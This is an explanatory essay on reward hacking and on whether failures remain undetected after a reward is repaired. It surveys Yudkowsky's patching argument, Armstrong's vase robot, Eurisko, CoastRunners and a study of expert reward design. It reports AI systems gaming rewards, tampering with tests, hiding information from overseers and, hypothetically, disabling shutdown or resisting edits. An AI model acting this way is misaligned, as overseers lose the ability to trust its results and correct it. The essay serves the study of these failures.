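# Do unknown failures remain after a reward is repaired, and is that peculiar to learned rewards?

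## Rewards, repairs and the failures that are left

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Engineers use it on robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. The reward seldom captures exactly what they want, so training sometimes produces behaviour that scores well but is useless or harmful. When engineers see this, they repair the reward and train again. The residual-failure problem concerns the failures that remain after these repairs, and in particular whether the people in charge would know how to recognise them.

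### What the reward stands in for

The designers of a house-cleaning robot want clean rooms with everything where it belongs. This is the target, meaning what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone can write it down. Training needs a score that a computer can calculate many thousands of times, such as one that goes up as the robot's camera picks up less clutter. This score is the reward. Training on it produces a policy, the robot's way of choosing what to do in each situation.

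*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about trained systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a tidying robot rewarded for keeping visible clutter low. The robot could put things in the wrong cabinets or under tables, which would raise its reward without making the house tidier. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward in a way that does not serve the target.

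*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had earlier described several such cases with a fictional cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. The subtlest case ties the reward to the amount of bleach the robot uses. In ordinary cleaning, bleach use and cleanliness rise together, so a designer who compared the two beforehand would find the measure sound. The measure fails once training searches for ways to use bleach, because pouring it down the drain earns as much reward as scrubbing with it. Optimisation pressure is how hard training searches for higher-scoring behaviour, and a measure that works under light pressure can fail under heavy pressure.

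Simplifying the target can make a reward hackable even when there is no camera to fool. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. Suppose the designer gives one point per room. The attic and bedroom together then score 2 and the kitchen alone scores 1, although the owner would rather have the kitchen (3 against 2.5). If the bedroom were worth 2, the owner would be indifferent between those options, and the flat reward would no longer put any pair of options in the wrong order. For this house, hacking is possible exactly when the reward ranks some two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. The designer can't check this without knowing the owner's values, which the flat reward was meant to avoid writing out.

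### Three kinds of reward

A hand-written reward is a formula that a person wrote. For the cleaning robot, it might subtract one point for each object on the floor and ten points for a broken dish. Many such formulas are weighted sums like this one. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) gave a simulated self-driving car a weighted sum of six features, including its distance from other vehicles and its progress along the road. Language models now draft some of these formulas, but they still start from a description of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that use language models this way.

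For some tasks nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. People can still recognise a clean table, and a learned reward uses their judgements. In the paper's method, three processes run side by side. The policy acts, and the computer records it. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model gives every clip a score, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict the picks. If two clips have total scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives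 88%. The policy is trained to get higher scores from the reward model.

People act as judges for a learned reward, and their ratings are the data used to train it. A few hours of judging can support a very long training run, because the reward model does nearly all the scoring. Applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. He calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

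A program-checked reward comes from an automatic check that people write, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for mathematics. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one scoring rule, taken from a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The rule gives 1 point for an answer in the right format and −1 otherwise. It then adds 2 points if the answer matches the key, subtracts 1.5 if it does not fully match, and subtracts 2 if there is no readable answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says such rewards are attractive because a program returns the same score every time and flattery cannot change it. However, they only work for tasks that a program can check. For the cleaning robot, a program could compare the positions of forty tagged objects with a list of where they belong, but it would have no way to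 check for dust.

The kinds of reward overlap. People write checks too, and a check differs from a hand-written reward mostly in that it tests a result against a standard instead of adding up measurements. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a language model decides whether an answer meets each item on a written list of criteria. The list is fixed, as it would be in a program, but the model can misjudge an answer, as a learned reward can.

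For all three kinds, people also have to notice when the trained system is doing the wrong thing. An overseer is whoever judges whether behaviour is a failure. This is usually a person, though engineers increasingly give part of the work to another model.

### Where a learned reward can go wrong

A learned reward takes more steps to produce than other rewards, and it helps to know which step introduced a fault. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the faults of RLHF into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

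The judges may approve the wrong thing. They may prefer a clip of a bare floor because they don't know that the laundry is now in the oven. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would reproduce this mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. This helps with lapses of attention, which cause errors in both directions, but not with a clip that misleads every judge in the same direction.

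Even when the judges are right, the reward model can mispredict their judgments. Many scoring rules can fit the same set of comparisons, and Casper and colleagues point out that this is true even with unlimited data. If the tidy rooms in the clips were all brightly lit, the reward model may have learned to reward brightness, and a policy trained on its scores would then learn to switch on lamps. Any judge who saw this would object. But engineers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and having people rate the outcome. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so, as Casper and colleagues note, a failure in training is likely to coincide with a failure in evaluation.

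The last possibility is that the reward was correct throughout training and the policy still learned a task other than the intended one. Suppose that in all the training houses the dirty dishes stood next to the sink. A policy that clears the area around the sink gets full reward in those houses, but in a house where people leave plates on the sofa, it competently clears that area and leaves the plates where they are.

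Two of these faults also occur with hand-written and program-checked rewards. A policy can learn the wrong thing under any reward, because this can happen even when the reward is computed correctly. People can also approve the wrong thing, since whoever writes a formula or a test decides in advance what to reward and may leave out something that matters. The third fault, mispredicting the judges, requires a reward model. The other kinds of reward have only a rough counterpart to it, when a sensor gives a wrong reading or a bug in the code makes the reward differ from what its writer meant to compute.

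### The repair loop

Engineers rarely get a reward right at the first attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the usual routine, in which they propose a reward, train a policy, look at how it behaves, revise the reward and repeat. In the more formal account by He and Dragan, the designer starts with a handful of situations and writes a reward that leads to good behaviour in all of them. When the reward leads to bad behaviour in a new situation, the designer adds that situation to the set and writes a reward that works for the whole set. The designer does this again each time another failure turns up.

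He and Dragan assume that there are more possible situations than any designer could test. They also expect the loop to continue after the system is in use, as when a self-driving car meets a road layout that nobody foresaw. So at each pass through the loop, the designer has fitted the reward to the situations examined so far.

A patch is a change to the reward, its training data or the environment, meant to remove an observed failure. The simplest patch is a penalty, such as taking points away from the cleaning robot when its camera is covered. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a piece of code guarantees. A program checked whether each specification held. "Ensures true" always holds because it promises nothing, and it could outscore an honest attempt that failed the check, so the designers set the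 reward for such empty statements to zero. A penalty like this applies only to failures the designers can describe or detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that, in experiments that allowed both detectable and undetectable hacks, penalising the detected hacks left policies with a high rate of undetected ones.

Engineers usually repair a learned reward by adding training data. They show the judges clips of the lamp-switching robot, the judges reject them, and the reward model is trained on those rejections. According to Casper and colleagues, teams commonly collect fresh judgements at intervals during training, because the policy tends to move towards behaviour on which the reward model is inaccurate.

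The third option is to change the environment rather than the reward, for instance by moving the camera to the ceiling, where the robot cannot cover it. This is common in coding tasks where a program checks the work to set the reward. In an early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), models found copies of the finished code that were still on the machine. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts at one family of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. The team removed the copies and protected the test files from tampering. Engineers often combine patches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning the files, running the tests in a separate environment, and having another model look for hacks among the answers that passed, with zero reward for any it found. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during a single run, even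 though the environments had been audited beforehand.

### Known, unlisted and unrecognisable failures

Suppose the owners of the cleaning robot have patched every failure they have seen. The covered camera was a known failure, which someone saw, understood and fixed. A residual failure is one that remains possible after every known failure has been patched, and there are two kinds.

An unlisted failure is one that the overseers would recognise if they saw it, but have not yet seen or looked for. For example, the robot has been stuffing toys into the saucepan cabinet, which nobody has opened. If the overseers looked inside, they would agree that this is not tidying.

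An unrecognisable failure is one that the overseers would mistake for success even while looking at it. For example, the robot might throw away a scrap of paper with the only copy of a phone number on it. An overseer who is watching thinks the paper is litter and approves.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the reward that came with the simulator, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. When two of the researchers rated clips for whether the robot had done its task, their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36). These figures are only suggestive, because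 there were just two raters and the benchmark's own scores have faults. But the force was measured directly, and an overseer who saw that reading next to the video would have known at once that something was wrong.

Whether a failure is unrecognisable therefore depends on the overseer as well as the behaviour. The owner of the phone number, for example, would have stopped the robot. Better instruments, more time or a different judge can turn an unrecognisable failure into an unlisted one, and a search can then turn it into a known one. But each patch starts from a failure that somebody has recognised, so some researchers expect repeated repair to leave the hidden failures in place.

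That expectation raises two questions. After overseers have patched every failure they know of, do others remain, and would the overseers recognise those if they saw them? And is this peculiar to learned rewards, where the reward model predicts human approval, or is it just as common when a person writes the formula or a program does the checking? For any given system, the relevant evidence is what the reward scored, which failure people knew about and how they fixed it, what remained and how people found it, and whether the overseers could have recognised it sooner.

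## The argument from patching: the happiness goal and the vase-breaking robot

The best-known reason to expect failures to remain after a reward is repaired comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website he used to explain ideas in AI safety, he argues that if programmers ban a system's best-scoring behaviour, the next-best is likely to be a similar one that falls just outside the ban.

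### The happiness goal

Yudkowsky's example is a system whose goal is to make people happy. He grants that the system has a workable concept of happiness, and that its programmers can see its plans before it acts on them and can edit its goal. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and make it more capable, which allows new plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the system administers heroin.

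After its next gain in capability, the system plans to give people cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the system plans to invent a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. They extend the penalty to machines, and it plans to pay people to do it instead. They extend the penalty to all involuntary drugging that produces happiness, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise that too, and the system goes back to helping landladies. Later, once it is capable enough to resist further editing, it finds the option of altering people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

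Each replacement is so similar to the plan before it because the penalty lowers one option's score without changing the reason it scored well. Suppose a joke is worth 5 points of happiness, heroin 90 and cocaine 85. If the penalty lowers heroin to −10, cocaine becomes the best option by a wide margin. Heroin scored well because it floods the brain with pleasure, and anything else that does this will score nearly as well.

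Yudkowsky also gives the pattern in general form. In round i, the system has a goal Uᵢ, and its best available option is Xᵢ, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, so the new goal is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. For a while, the best option under the new goal looks acceptable. Then more options become available, and the best one becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ just enough to avoid Pᵢ. Acceptable behavior after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked, because it covers only the options the system could reach at the time.

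In every round of this story, the programmers recognise the bad plan as soon as they see it. They had not listed heroin by advertisement as a failure, or the alteration of people's brains. They would recognise the last failure too, but the story ends badly because it appears when they can no longer patch it. Yudkowsky allows that people might survive if the system kept checking new plans with its users and accepting their edits, though he would not want to rely on that. So his example is relevant to whether failures remain after repair, but it gives no reason to think that overseers would fail to recognise them.

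### Where patching comes to an end

Yudkowsky expects the pattern only under three conditions. The first is that something searches for options that meet a criterion, so that when one option is blocked, the search can find another. The system in the story searches by comparing plans. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure does much of the searching, and the resulting policy need not plan.

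The second condition is a domain too rich for anyone to list every option near the banned one. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If a program's goal penalises playing in the centre, a person can go through the nine squares and confirm that no other square has the same effect without counting as "centre", so one patch is enough. Nobody can go through all the chemicals and tricks that would have much the same effect as heroin.

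The third condition is that nobody has given the system an exact statement of what is valuable. Chess is rich enough that people cannot say for certain which moves are good, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its measure of a good position. Yudkowsky adds a case in which patching a chess program would fail anyway. A weak early program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers banned that move, it might well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. They would need to find that reason, which lies in how the program chooses moves, not in the definition of winning.

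None of the three conditions depends on how the reward is produced. A formula, a reward model and a test suite can each leave out part of what people want, and training optimizes for a high score whichever is used. So if Yudkowsky is right, the failures that remain after a repair are not peculiar to learned rewards.

Yudkowsky explains the third condition with the word "poisonous". People need only one word for the idea, but the set of molecules that are safe to eat is extremely complicated. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" would likewise be a simple instruction for a system that already had a full account of what people consider bad, but he doubts that a handful of patches or labelled examples could supply that account. He would rather have a system choose among kinds of strategy that people have approved than among all strategies except the forbidden ones. He also notes that when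 a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people often replace it with one that barely complies. He calls this a poor analogy for an algorithm, but it shows the pattern in at least one kind of agent.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the first learned rewards for clips of behaviour, objected in the comments that people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals. Yudkowsky replied that systems built on human approval would probably also end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Christiano was talking about advanced systems, for which the question is still open. With today's systems, engineers do repair rewards much as Yudkowsky described, as the SpecRL team did with empty specifications.

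Yudkowsky's broader term for such problems is patch-resistant. A companion article, *Patch resistant*, defines calling a difficulty patch-resistant as thinking that most simple solutions will only make it reappear somewhere else. The difficulty may still be solvable. The article gives two usual causes. One is that what people want is complicated, as with happiness. The other is that the unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal. Suppose programmers give a system a shutdown function, and the system deletes it because it can achieve more while running. They penalise the deletion, so the system writes code that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a second system to carry on its work while it is off.

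The article also describes a case in which the patching did end. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but if there has just been an earthquake, the earthquake probably set it off. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic had to keep adding special rules. Bayesian networks, which represent what causes what and how likely each cause is, later handled all of these cases compactly. The patches had been needed because nobody had yet found the underlying structure. Yudkowsky doubts that human values have a similarly compact structure, because he thinks they consist of many independent parts, and getting one part right doesn't help with the others. This is the weakest point of the argument, because he supports it only with examples and an analogy to molecules, and a learning system might still learn many of those parts from data.

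### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, asked whether it could. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, he describes a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its owners add the patch "don't break any white vases". It then breaks a blue one, so they add a patch for blue vases, then for red ones, then for mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong proposes giving the robot the whole list and having it work out what the patches have in common, presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some generalisation of this kind, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

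He then tries a harder list: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey a drunk person's orders. He hopes a system might infer from enough patches like these that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether this is possible and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter was optimistic because image classifiers work well on pictures that weren't in their training data. A rule that memorises individual examples is usually more complicated than a general one, and the standard training method tends to find the simpler rule first. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours. Another commenter pointed out that a child told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking the blue ones is allowed. These are good arguments, and they suggest that a system that understands ordinary concepts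 well would need far fewer patches than the robot in the story.

The weakness in this argument, raised in a further reply, is that the preference for simple rules helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, then "reward comes from people pressing the button" may be the simplest rule that fits everything the system has observed. A system that learned this rule would try to get the button pressed by any means.

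The vase robot has the same problem, even without a button. Every patch began with a breakage that somebody noticed. "Never break a vase" fits all of those patches, and so does "never break a vase that anyone will miss". Under the second rule, the robot could break a vase and hide the pieces under the sofa. More patches of this kind would not distinguish between the two rules. Somebody would have to find the hidden pieces and tell the robot that hidden breakages count too.

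Armstrong later developed the proposal in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), where a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point per turn and 100 points if it runs over a baby. Given only those penalties, it steers round the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong wants the robot to treat a patch as evidence. The robot would read "avoid the baby" as "people are telling me to avoid the baby", which suggests that people may care about other objects too.

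Armstrong supposes that people value about one object in six, and that each valued object is worth 10 points, a tenth of the baby's value. Crushing an unknown object therefore loses 10/6, or about 1.7 points, on average. Each turn loses one point, so going round an object is worth one extra turn but not two. In his grid, the best route takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

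Armstrong also considers the case where the owners' estimate is wrong. Suppose that, looking back, they would say they valued one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve, then raise this to one in nine after regretting some of the crushing, and finally to one in six. Because their corrections always go upwards, the robot can continue the trend to one in three. This doubles the expected loss from crushing an object, so the robot can take a route that crosses only one.

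This would prevent many unlisted failures, because the robot becomes careful about objects nobody has mentioned. However, its correction depends on people's regrets, and people can only regret a loss they notice. If the robot regularly crushed something valuable that its owners took for rubbish, their estimates would not rise as a result. Wei Dai, a commenter, raised a related problem by asking how the system could discover a mistake about something to which people had confidently assigned no value. Armstrong answered that this part of the proposal was still underdeveloped. In the post itself, he left open whether some human uncertainty would be beyond what the system could model.

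### Eurisko and the war game

The examples so far are thought experiments. A commenter on Armstrong's first post offered a real case, the program Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford around 1980. Eurisko searched for designs that won simulated battles, though it did not use reinforcement learning as engineers now practise it. People also changed the rules to stop it.

The battles came from a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design fleets within a fixed budget. Each ship has about 50 settings, and a fleet can have up to 100 different ships (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). The game's designers had made a detailed mathematical model that convinced them the best fleet was about twenty huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko simulated battles for some 1,300 hours of computer time and arrived at a fleet of 96 smaller ships, most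 of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that no normal enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would effectively start again. Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament.

Many of Eurisko's designs relied on details of the rules that had no counterpart in naval combat. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, and the ship fought on as before.

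The organisers then patched the game by banning repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. They also slowed a manoeuvre that swapped damaged warships for fresh ones officially serving as fuel carriers. In a companion paper, Lenat claims that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) reports Lenat as saying that the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, and that Eurisko won again.

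The case supports Yudkowsky's broad claim better than his specific one. New exploits appeared soon after the patches, but the 1982 fleet was not a close variant of the 1981 fleet. Its ships were mostly fast and had no armour, whereas the earlier ones were slow and heavily armoured. The general rule that Eurisko had learned from its battles, that nearly extreme designs tend to win, carried over. By Lenat's account, the patches also created failures as well as removing them, which the happiness story leaves out.

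The organisers had studied the game closely and still expected large ships to win. Once they saw the winning fleet, they knew they didn't want it. The exploits were unlisted failures, and a computer search could have found them before the tournament, as Eurisko's did.

The evidence is limited because Lenat guided the program himself and most of the story is his own account. Each morning he went through the results, discarding bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he credited himself with 60% of the win. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts that he guarded the program's code so closely that outsiders had little to check until it turned up in public archives. One later reader of the rulebooks has argued that the rules allowed ships to fire only on the enemy, which would rule out the ship that sank itself.

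Eurisko gave each of its rules of thumb a score for its worth, and one new rule soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see what the rule did so well until they watched it closely. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The problem was hard to patch because the rules could rewrite Eurisko's code, including any safeguard placed there. Lenat finally moved part of the code to where the rules could not change it. This protected the scoring from a whole class of tampering, whereas a penalty would have stopped only one trick.

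### What is true by definition and what is not

The claim that repeated patching leaves behind the failures nobody recognised is very nearly true by definition. If people fix every failure they recognise, any that remain are ones they didn't recognise. This doesn't show that any do remain. Any misprints left in a book after proofreading are likewise ones that nobody noticed, but there may be none left. And if overseers *have not* recognised a failure, it doesn't follow that they *could not* recognise it.

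Three further claims are substantive, and each could be false for a given system. The first is that some failures remain. None need remain in tic-tac-toe, but Yudkowsky's argument and the Eurisko case make it likely that some do in a rich domain. The second is that training moves the policy towards the remaining failures, which happens only if they score better than good behaviour and the search is strong enough to find them. The third is that these failures matter. Owners could tolerate a robot that shelves books in a slightly wrong order, for example.

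Patching alone can leave a system whose remaining failures are mostly hard to notice. Suppose a system has 100 possible failures. In each round of testing, overseers have a 50% chance of noticing each of 80 of them and a 1% chance of noticing each of the other 20. They remove every failure they notice, and the repairs create no new ones. After five rounds, an average of 80 × 0.5⁵ = 2.5 of the easy-to-notice failures remain, along with 20 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 19 of the hard-to-notice ones.

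| Rounds of repair | Easy to notice | Hard to notice | Total | Hard-to-notice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 19.8 | 59.8 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 19.6 | 39.6 | 49% |
| 3 | 10 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 66% |
| 4 | 5 | 19.2 | 24.2 | 79% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 88% |

Removing the failures people notice is enough to raise the hard-to-notice share from 20% to 88%, even with nothing in the example searching for a high score or trying to hide. The rise does not mean the system has become worse, since the total number of failures has fallen by more than three quarters and the number of hard-to-notice ones is slightly lower. If every failure were equally likely, the system would now go wrong about a fifth as often as before.

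The overseers could still wrongly conclude from their own records that almost nothing is left to fix. They find about 40 failures in the first round and can expect fewer than two in the sixth, but more than 21 remain. If each hard failure has a 1% chance of being noticed per round, it would take 69 rounds to remove half of them. The same overseers with the same instruments would never notice an unrecognisable failure, however many rounds they ran.

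If all 100 failures score higher than good behaviour, and training is strong enough to find whichever scores highest, the policy will adopt a failure as long as one remains. Cutting the total from 100 to 21.5 therefore gives little protection. If being hard to notice is unrelated to the score, the chance that the policy adopts a hard-to-notice failure equals their share of the remaining failures, which rises from 20% before any repairs to about 88% after five rounds.

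There may well be a connection, because when noticed failures lose reward, unnoticed ones score relatively higher. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes the stronger claim that training on human approval selects for whatever people systematically overlook. The remaining failures can matter, since a theorem about rewards that omit something people value gives conditions under which further optimisation eventually does harm.

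Optimisation can also help the overseers by making a rare failure frequent. If a robot breaks a vase only once in a thousand visits, the failure may be hard to notice because it is rare. If training makes the robot break vases on every visit, the owners will soon find out, and the 1% chance of noticing no longer applies. But a failure may also be hard to notice because it looks like good work, as with the discarded phone number. Training can make that kind of failure happen every day without making it easier to see.

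## Rewards written by hand

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent (a system that acts and learns from reward) to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but players also score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, rather than a learned model of human approval, and assumed that a boat with a high score would be racing well.

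The result became the example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Dharna and colleagues quote at length. The boat turned into a lagoon and drove in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

People caught this failure because anyone who watched for a few seconds could see that the boat was not racing. They could not have seen this from the score alone. The game was part of an internal benchmark for comparing training methods, where a score 20% above human players would have looked excellent.

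The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a bonus for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based reward, the boat would gain a point for every metre it moved towards the finish and lose a point for every metre it moved back, so a full circle would earn nothing, whereas each circle in the lagoon earned the boat more points.

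### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been placed elsewhere. A reward can therefore look harmless until someone considers it together with the environment. Dharna et al. divide exploits into those that use a flaw in the score and those that use a flaw in the environment, such as a bug or a rule that the designers took for granted but left out.

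Researchers who trained agents on battles in StarCraft II ran into two failures. They first gave the agents a bonus for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the battle. The researchers patched this. In runs without such bonuses, the reward rose steadily and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the trained system controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought quite well. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer worked.

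In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the players found new exploits after researchers patched the first one. The playing area was endless at first, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' walls, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the edge of the playing area so the seekers couldn't use them. The later exploits relied on different faults in the simulated physics, so the first patch could hardly have prevented them.

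Sometimes people needed an instrument to see the failure. In an older experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output fluctuated rapidly. The researchers worked out that the circuit was a radio receiver amplifying signals from nearby computers. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, and over that time the signals were steady enough to score well.

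A failure can also go unnoticed because no earlier system was good enough to find it. In one task in NetHack, a dungeon game, the agent has to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. A new method achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate. In recordings, its agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which earned the reward because the program checked only appearance. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and they recommend distrusting a reward even after extensive testing.

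### Exploits that never reach a collection

The 26 anecdotes in the collection are there because somebody noticed something surprising. Researchers who mistook a failure for success would have published it as a success or put the system to use. The collection therefore can't show how often hand-written rewards lead to failures that look like good work.

It does contain an example of one, from outside reinforcement learning. Researchers trained a pair of networks to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs. The score rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals. No part of the score was learned from human approval, although a trained network judged whether the maps looked real. The maps looked right to people too, so somebody who judged only the maps would have approved them. But in one reconstruction, a pattern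 of black dots reappeared on a roof that the map had shown as plain grey. The first network had hidden the details of the photograph in variations too faint to see, and the second network used them to reconstruct it. The best-known case of an agent fooling people who watch it, a robot hand that seemed to hold an object, involved a learned reward.

To find out how common less visible flaws are, researchers need a sample of rewards that weren't chosen because they had failed. Two studies come closer to such a sample. One asked experts to write new rewards, and the other audited published ones.

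### Thirty experts and a simple task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a task so simple that they could write down the target exactly. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between them. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The target is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

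The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the target. Then they changed a training setting, such as the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, and ranked the rewards again. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward produced at most about 20,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training at 0.99, and at least 86,000 at 0.8.

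Changing the training algorithm had a similar effect. When 107 rewards were ranked under each of four algorithms, the highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.25. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another. A designer who adjusts a reward until training goes well may therefore have tailored it to one way of training, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

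They then recruited 30 people with research experience or thorough coursework in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten best entries earned a bonus of $10. Participants tried about four rewards on average. The researchers checked for overfitting in the 22 who had tried more than one and whose final reward was correct at least in easy layouts. Fifteen (68%) had already tried a reward that did much better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms.

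More seriously, 16 of the 30 rewards (53%) described the wrong task. Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each reward, so poor training could not affect the result, and checked whether it did as well on the target as the best possible behaviour. Twenty-five rewards passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners.

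The main cause was that most participants (83%) rated each state by how good it was in itself. They gave the highest number to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both. But training adds up the reward over the whole run, so an agent may earn more reward in total by staying in a fairly good state than by taking a long walk to an excellent one.

One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. Suppose, for simplicity, that thirst always returns ten steps after the agent leaves the water. The agent can either make round trips to the food or stay at the water and keep drinking, which leaves it hungry but earns 0.5 points a step.

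| Distance to the food | Walking there | Eating | Walking back thirsty | Round trip | Staying at the water for as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 × 0.5 | 7 × 1 | 3 × −0.05 | 8.35 | 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 |
| 9 steps | 9 × 0.5 | 1 × 1 | 9 × −0.05 | 5.05 | 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 |

The reward favours eating when the food is nearby, but when the food is far away, the best policy is to stand at the water for the entire run and never eat. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect points at the water.

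This is an unlisted failure. Anyone who watched the agent in the far layout would see that it never ate. But the program placed the food and water at random for each new agent, so a participant who trained only a few agents may never have seen that layout. Booth and colleagues take the result as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants.

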